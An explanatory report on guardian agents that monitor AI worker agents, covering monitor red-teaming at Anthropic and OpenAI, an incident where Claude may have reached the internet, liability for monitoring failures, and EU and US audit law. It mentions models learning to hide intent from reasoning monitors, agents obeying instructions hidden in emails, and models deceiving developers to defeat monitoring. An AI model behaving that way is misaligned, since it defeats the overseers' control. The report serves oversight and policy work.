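A company's own staff may not think of the attacks that an outsider would try. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October, it reported that one METR employee and one from the research organisation Redwood Research had also found new weaknesses in a similar three-week test at OpenAI. These findings don't show how often the monitors miss a harmful action in ordinary use.

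Gathering records for outsiders can itself reveal what an AI agent missed. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, using an AI agent to search. The company found three incidents and disclosed them on 30 July 2026. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

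Outside testers depend on the company for access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending a total of six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI could redact their account. They state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

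*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) identifies a subtler pressure on auditors, who may believe their future work or access depends on favourable findings. It recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before staff move between auditor and client, and limits on selling the client other services. It also notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it, so there may be few qualified people without a stake.

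### Who should supply the monitor

A company choosing a guardian agent faces the same tension between access and independence. It can buy one from the maker of the worker agent's model or from a separate supplier.

The best argument for having the agent's maker supply the monitor is access. The maker can often read reasoning that customers can't, while a separate guardian may receive only the tool calls. The maker also knows what changed in the latest version and can update the monitor the same day it updates the model.

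The best argument for a separate supplier is that it has less to lose from bad news about the agent. A maker damages its own product if its monitor reports serious failures, and makes the product less pleasant to use if the monitor often interrupts customers. The maker also controls training, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* cites a finding by Baker and colleagues that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning teaches the model to hide its intent. A maker could do this by accident, and its monitor would then find less to report.

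Gartner's case for separate guardians is mainly about coverage. According to *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, a summary on the same wiki, a cloud company's safeguards cover only its own cloud, so they can't oversee agents that work across several. Cato Networks highlights the guide's advice to prefer guardians that are independent of agent platforms. Cato is one of the security suppliers listed in the guide, so it stands to gain if customers follow that advice. A separate supplier that sells protection may also profit from raising too many alarms.

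A guardian agent bought from a separate supplier may still be built on the same model as the agent it monitors, which could make it slightly more lenient. In a test of responses on child safety, *CAREBench* (2026) found that models were modestly less likely to judge a response unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family. The analysis accounted for differences in the judges' strictness and the responses' quality, but it didn't cover agents' actions.

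For most companies, the maker's access to the inside of the model is a good reason to use its monitor for inline checks, as long as the maker doesn't also evaluate that monitor. The company should choose the planted violations, draw the random samples and keep the monitor's logs where the maker can't change them. It can do all of this without access to the inside of the model, and even a fairly small firm can review a sample of 300.

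### When people can't judge the answer

This programme works for payments because an employee can find out whether a supplier changed banks. It works less well if a worker agent writes software or conducts research that the reviewers don't understand, because they couldn't reliably label a sample and might not know which violations to plant.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus treats checking AI supervisors as an open research problem. Its section on highly capable systems covers "scalable oversight", or methods that let less capable systems supervise more capable ones. A central gap is that nobody has verified whether the supervising AI systems behave as their developers intend. This gap is becoming more serious because AI developers increasingly use AI in their own research, including to oversee safety. If they delegate enough of that work, they may no longer understand how well their oversight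 works.

Researchers have proposed giving the weaker supervisor more computing power, or having two capable systems argue opposite sides before a judge. The consensus notes that these methods might not work for systems that surpass human abilities. Another approach pairs people with weaker models they have better reason to trust.

Researchers are also trying to calculate how reliable a chain of supervisors would be if each one oversaw a system somewhat stronger than itself. If three levels of supervision must all work, and each works 90% of the time independently of the others, the whole chain works about 73% of the time. Adding a level can therefore make oversight less reliable, unless it catches mistakes that the other levels miss.

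The consensus warns that research into better ways to supervise powerful systems could also help developers build systems that people can no longer reliably monitor.

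## Who is answerable when monitoring fails

Even a well-tested guardian agent will make mistakes, and some will cost money. In the payment example, the loss could fall on the company that deployed the agent, the supplier of the worker agent, the supplier of the guardian, or the employee who approved the payment. A thief would also be liable, but the company might never find the thief.

The guardian can release the 4,800 euros to a thief or hold a legitimate payment. Either way, the unpaid supplier has a contract only with the company, so it will ask the company for its money.

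### The company answers first

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows why a company can't simply blame its software. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A linked page on the same site said they could not. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund.

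Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and found the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He awarded CA$650.88 in damages.

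The ruling is narrow. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision. It also concerned wrong information rather than an action such as a payment. Only Moffatt and the airline were parties, so Rivers didn't have to divide the blame between the airline and whoever built the chatbot.

Moffatt won only because Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Where liability depends on reasonable care, a company could cite the tests it ran on its guardian agent. Those tests wouldn't help much with an unpaid invoice, because a company that buys goods owes the price however careful it has been.

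Air Canada's lack of evidence also weakened its case. It relied on contract terms that it never produced, and Rivers rejected that defence. The airline offered no figure for the proper fare, so he accepted Moffatt's. A company that can't produce its agent's trace could be in a similar position.

Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, argue that delegating work to AI agents does not reduce a company's legal duties. They advise companies to distinguish what an agent can access from what it is authorized to do. The payment agent, for example, can edit bank details in the register, but company policy does not authorize it to accept an unconfirmed change. The lawyers also suggest that well-designed controls can help a company show it acted responsibly when an agent misbehaves.

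### The guardian releases a fraudulent payment

Suppose the email was a fraud and the guardian let the transfer through. The company would normally still owe the supplier 4,800 euros, because it has paid somebody else. Whether it can recover the money from its own suppliers depends on its contracts and on why the guardian failed:

| Why the fraud got through | Who looks most answerable | What would show it |
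|---|---|---|
| A fault made the guardian skip its rule on changed accounts | The guardian's supplier | The rule and software version recorded with the verdict |
| The guardian's language model misjudged the email | Usually the company, unless the guardian misses more than its supplier promised | Results on planted frauds |
| The guardian never received the email | Whoever connected it to the company's systems | A record of what the guardian received |
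| An employee confirmed the account by ringing the number in the email | The company, through its employee | A record of the number called |

The second case is the hardest for the company. Every language model misses some frauds, so if the supplier promised to catch 95% of them, a single miss doesn't show that it broke the promise. The company would have to show that the guardian caught less than 95% over many cases, and for that it would need test results from before the dispute.

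The supplier of the worker agent would probably reply that agents are known to follow instructions hidden in emails, and that the company chose to let this one edit bank details. The company would have a better case if the supplier had promised that the agent would resist such instructions, or had replaced the underlying model without telling anyone.

Outsiders will usually treat the employee's mistake as the company's. It would be unfair for the company to blame her for approving a transfer if the prompt didn't show where the account number came from, or if it was her fiftieth prompt that day. In Anthropic's experiment, most professional testers approved a clearly dangerous command. A company can reasonably hold an approver responsible for a payment only if she has the time, information and authority to refuse it.

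### The guardian blocks a proper payment

Now suppose the supplier really has changed banks. An employee has confirmed the new account and recorded the call, but the guardian holds the transfer anyway. After ten days without payment, the supplier stops deliveries and the company's production line stands idle. The loss could be many times the invoice amount.

To the supplier, this is a late payment, and the guardian's mistake does not excuse the company, just as its chatbot's mistake did not excuse Air Canada. The company's claim against the guardian's vendor may also be weak, because buyers know that guardians raise false alarms and the company may have chosen the alert threshold itself. Its claim would be stronger if the guardian ignored a valid confirmation, or broke down and held every invoice for two days. Even then, the contract may exclude knock-on losses such as idle production.

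The worker agent's supplier bears little responsibility, since the agent proposed the right payment. The supplier would bear more if the agent had recorded the confirmation in a form the guardian couldn't read.

Most of the damage in this case came from the ten-day wait for review rather than from the false alarm itself. If someone had reviewed the held payment within an hour, the false alarm would have cost almost nothing. A company that installs a guardian without assigning staff to review its queue is therefore largely responsible for the losses from the guardian's false alarms.

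Companies can settle some of these questions when they buy a guardian. The contract could specify detection and false alarm rates on agreed test cases and how quickly the supplier must repair a breakdown. It could also guarantee access to the guardian's records after a dispute begins.

### Product liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is another way to hold a software supplier liable, but not for this kind of loss. It treats software, which would include both worker agents and guardians, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

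However, only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage, mainly death and injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The company in the payment example couldn't recover its 4,800 euros under the directive, because it is not an individual and its loss is purely financial. The directive would matter more if a guardian failed to stop a household agent from deleting a family's photographs.

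### Duties under the EU AI Act

The rules above concern who pays after a loss. The EU AI Act imposes duties that apply whether or not anything has gone wrong. Its logging and oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems. An agent that screens job applications would normally be high-risk, but one that pays invoices probably wouldn't be.

The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it at work:

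| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build automatic logging into the system |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs that are under its control |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The rule on built-in logging requires a level of traceability that depends on the system's purpose, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 12 Logging Recordkeeping Deployer Obligations*. A provider must keep logs only if they are under its control, according to the text reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, and the same limit applies to deployers. If the guardian's supplier stores all the verdicts on its own servers, the deployer may therefore need a contract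 to obtain them.

Monitoring also creates a duty to act. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk, as the Act defines it, must suspend use of the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A guardian's alerts could give a deployer reason to think a system presents a risk. If the guardian repeatedly flagged the hiring agent for rejecting older applicants and nobody reviewed the alerts, its log would be evidence against the company.

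The EU had planned to apply most of these duties from August 2026, but it postponed them that July. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a product under EU safety law, such as a medical device

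A system already in use before its date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The definition of a significant change will matter a lot for AI agents, since a provider may replace an agent's underlying model several times a year.

The amended Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any supplier whose tool or component becomes part of it. The agreement must cover the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. A guardian that the provider builds into its hiring agent would fall under this rule. It is less clear that the rule covers a guardian that the deployer buys separately and runs beside the agent. Free, open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models.

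### Whether a guardian can do the human overseeing

A guardian agent can't satisfy the human-oversight duty by itself, because Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to "natural persons" who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The design rule in INNOQ's *Article 14* uses the same term.

A guardian agent can still support human overseers. The law firms Mishcon de Reya and activeMind.legal reproduce the list of what overseers must be able to do, as far as appropriate: understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, override that output, and stop the system safely. A guardian can help them notice anomalies by flagging unusual actions, and help them stop the system safely by holding an action until a person decides.

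But a guardian gives people one more output to rely on too much. The students in the study by Park and colleagues, for example, mostly agreed with the detecting agent. Overseers should therefore review a sample of unflagged actions as well, and be able to stop the worker agent without the guardian's agreement.

The separate duty to monitor the system is more flexible. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, but doesn't require a person to do it. A guardian agent could do most of this work, as long as the instructions allow it and somebody is responsible for suspending the system and reporting incidents.

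IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisational chart isn't enough to prove that a company has human oversight. It recommends naming a reviewer and documenting the decisions that person may take, the events that trigger an intervention, how problems are escalated, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. A guardian agent's log can supply the trigger and part of the record, but the company has to appoint the reviewer and give them the authority to act.

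### Audit laws in California and Illinois

Two American states passed laws on AI audits in 2026. Neither treats a guardian agent as an auditor, although both could lead an auditor to examine one.

California's *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) regulates AI auditors but doesn't require any company to hire one. It defines an AI auditor as a person or firm that evaluates AI systems or models for somebody else. A "covered AI audit" assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit in California without registering with the state.

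A registered auditor must give the client a signed report with the results, suggested remedies where appropriate, and any material gaps in the evidence. The requirement to report gaps would be useful for AI agents, because an auditor who had only the gateway's records would have to disclose that they had not examined other paths.

A guardian is neither a person nor a company, so it can't register. It also doesn't normally do what the law calls an audit, because it checks individual actions rather than the controls around them. But a guardian's supplier might need to register if it also sold a report assessing whether a customer's controls met California law. The supplier still couldn't do a covered audit of any control it had designed or operated for that customer, including its own guardian. Licensed accountants have a separate way to comply, under their own professional standards.

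The state leaves much of the audit method unspecified. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Another bill, SB 813, would have a state commission write such standards, according to a July 2026 California Assembly analysis.

Illinois requires annual independent audits, but only of the largest AI developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this requirement to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California and New York use the same thresholds in their own laws on such models but do not require such audits (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

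From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire a third-party auditor every year to check its compliance. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor's report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, a list of the people involved and the lead auditor's signature. An audit by software alone would not meet these requirements, though auditors could presumably use software to read the records.

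The plan must cover the risk that a model evades oversight while the developer uses it internally, so an auditor would have good reason to examine any automated monitors that a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI runs over its own agents. Developers must also report certain critical safety incidents within 72 hours. One such incident is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to defeat monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

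The Illinois law would not help the company that paid a thief. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A company that buys an agent from a developer covered by the law may learn something from the published audit summary, but the law doesn't require an audit of the guardian agent that the company installs itself.

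### The people in the traces

All these parties would want a complete trace after a dispute, but it contains a lot of personal information. The payment agent reads the whole accounts mailbox, so its trace could include a supplier's bank details, an employee's note about sick leave, and a customer's complaint. The trace also records which employee approved each payment and how long she took. A guardian receives much of this information, and an audit twin stores another copy.

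The AI Act doesn't override data protection law. Its six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law, particularly EU law on personal data, provides otherwise. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company can generally keep personal data only for as long as it needs the data for the purpose it is processing it for, so a possible future need is a weak reason to keep every email the agent has read.

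Audit records can last much longer. California requires registered auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least 10 years. In Illinois, the developer must keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. Neither rule requires a company to keep all its traces that long. But if an auditor copies parts of a trace into the supporting documents, any personal data in those parts may stay on file for a decade.

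A company could keep full traces for a fixed period, perhaps six months, and then erase the message contents, as *aiAuthZ* allows. If somebody disputed a payment during that period, the company would keep the full trace until the dispute was over. This would have been enough for the supplier who complained after three weeks, but if the supplier had waited a year, the company might not have been able to replay the decision.

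An audit twin can also make a trace less intrusive by replacing names and account numbers with codes, but this works less well for free text. The details in an email can reveal who wrote it, and removing them may also remove the sentence that misled the agent.

Employees also have an interest in knowing about the monitoring. The AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This requirement may not apply to a guardian that only checks payments. But if managers began using its records to rate how quickly or carefully the accounts staff work, the monitoring could fall into the Act's high-risk category for employment.

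The company also has to decide who may read the traces. The guardian needs automatic access to everything relevant to its verdict, but the employee who reviews a held payment needs only the records for that payment. The company could reserve full traces for people investigating a specific incident and log everyone who opens them. Illinois has a comparable arrangement for its audits. Auditors may see unredacted material, but the developer can require them to read it on its premises and can restrict notes and copies. The public gets a redacted report.

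If the guardian runs on its supplier's servers, the company would have to send the supplier the email, the invoice and part of the register for the guardian to judge the 4,800-euro payment. The contract should limit how long the supplier may keep this material and which of its staff may read it, and should state whether the supplier may use it to train its models.
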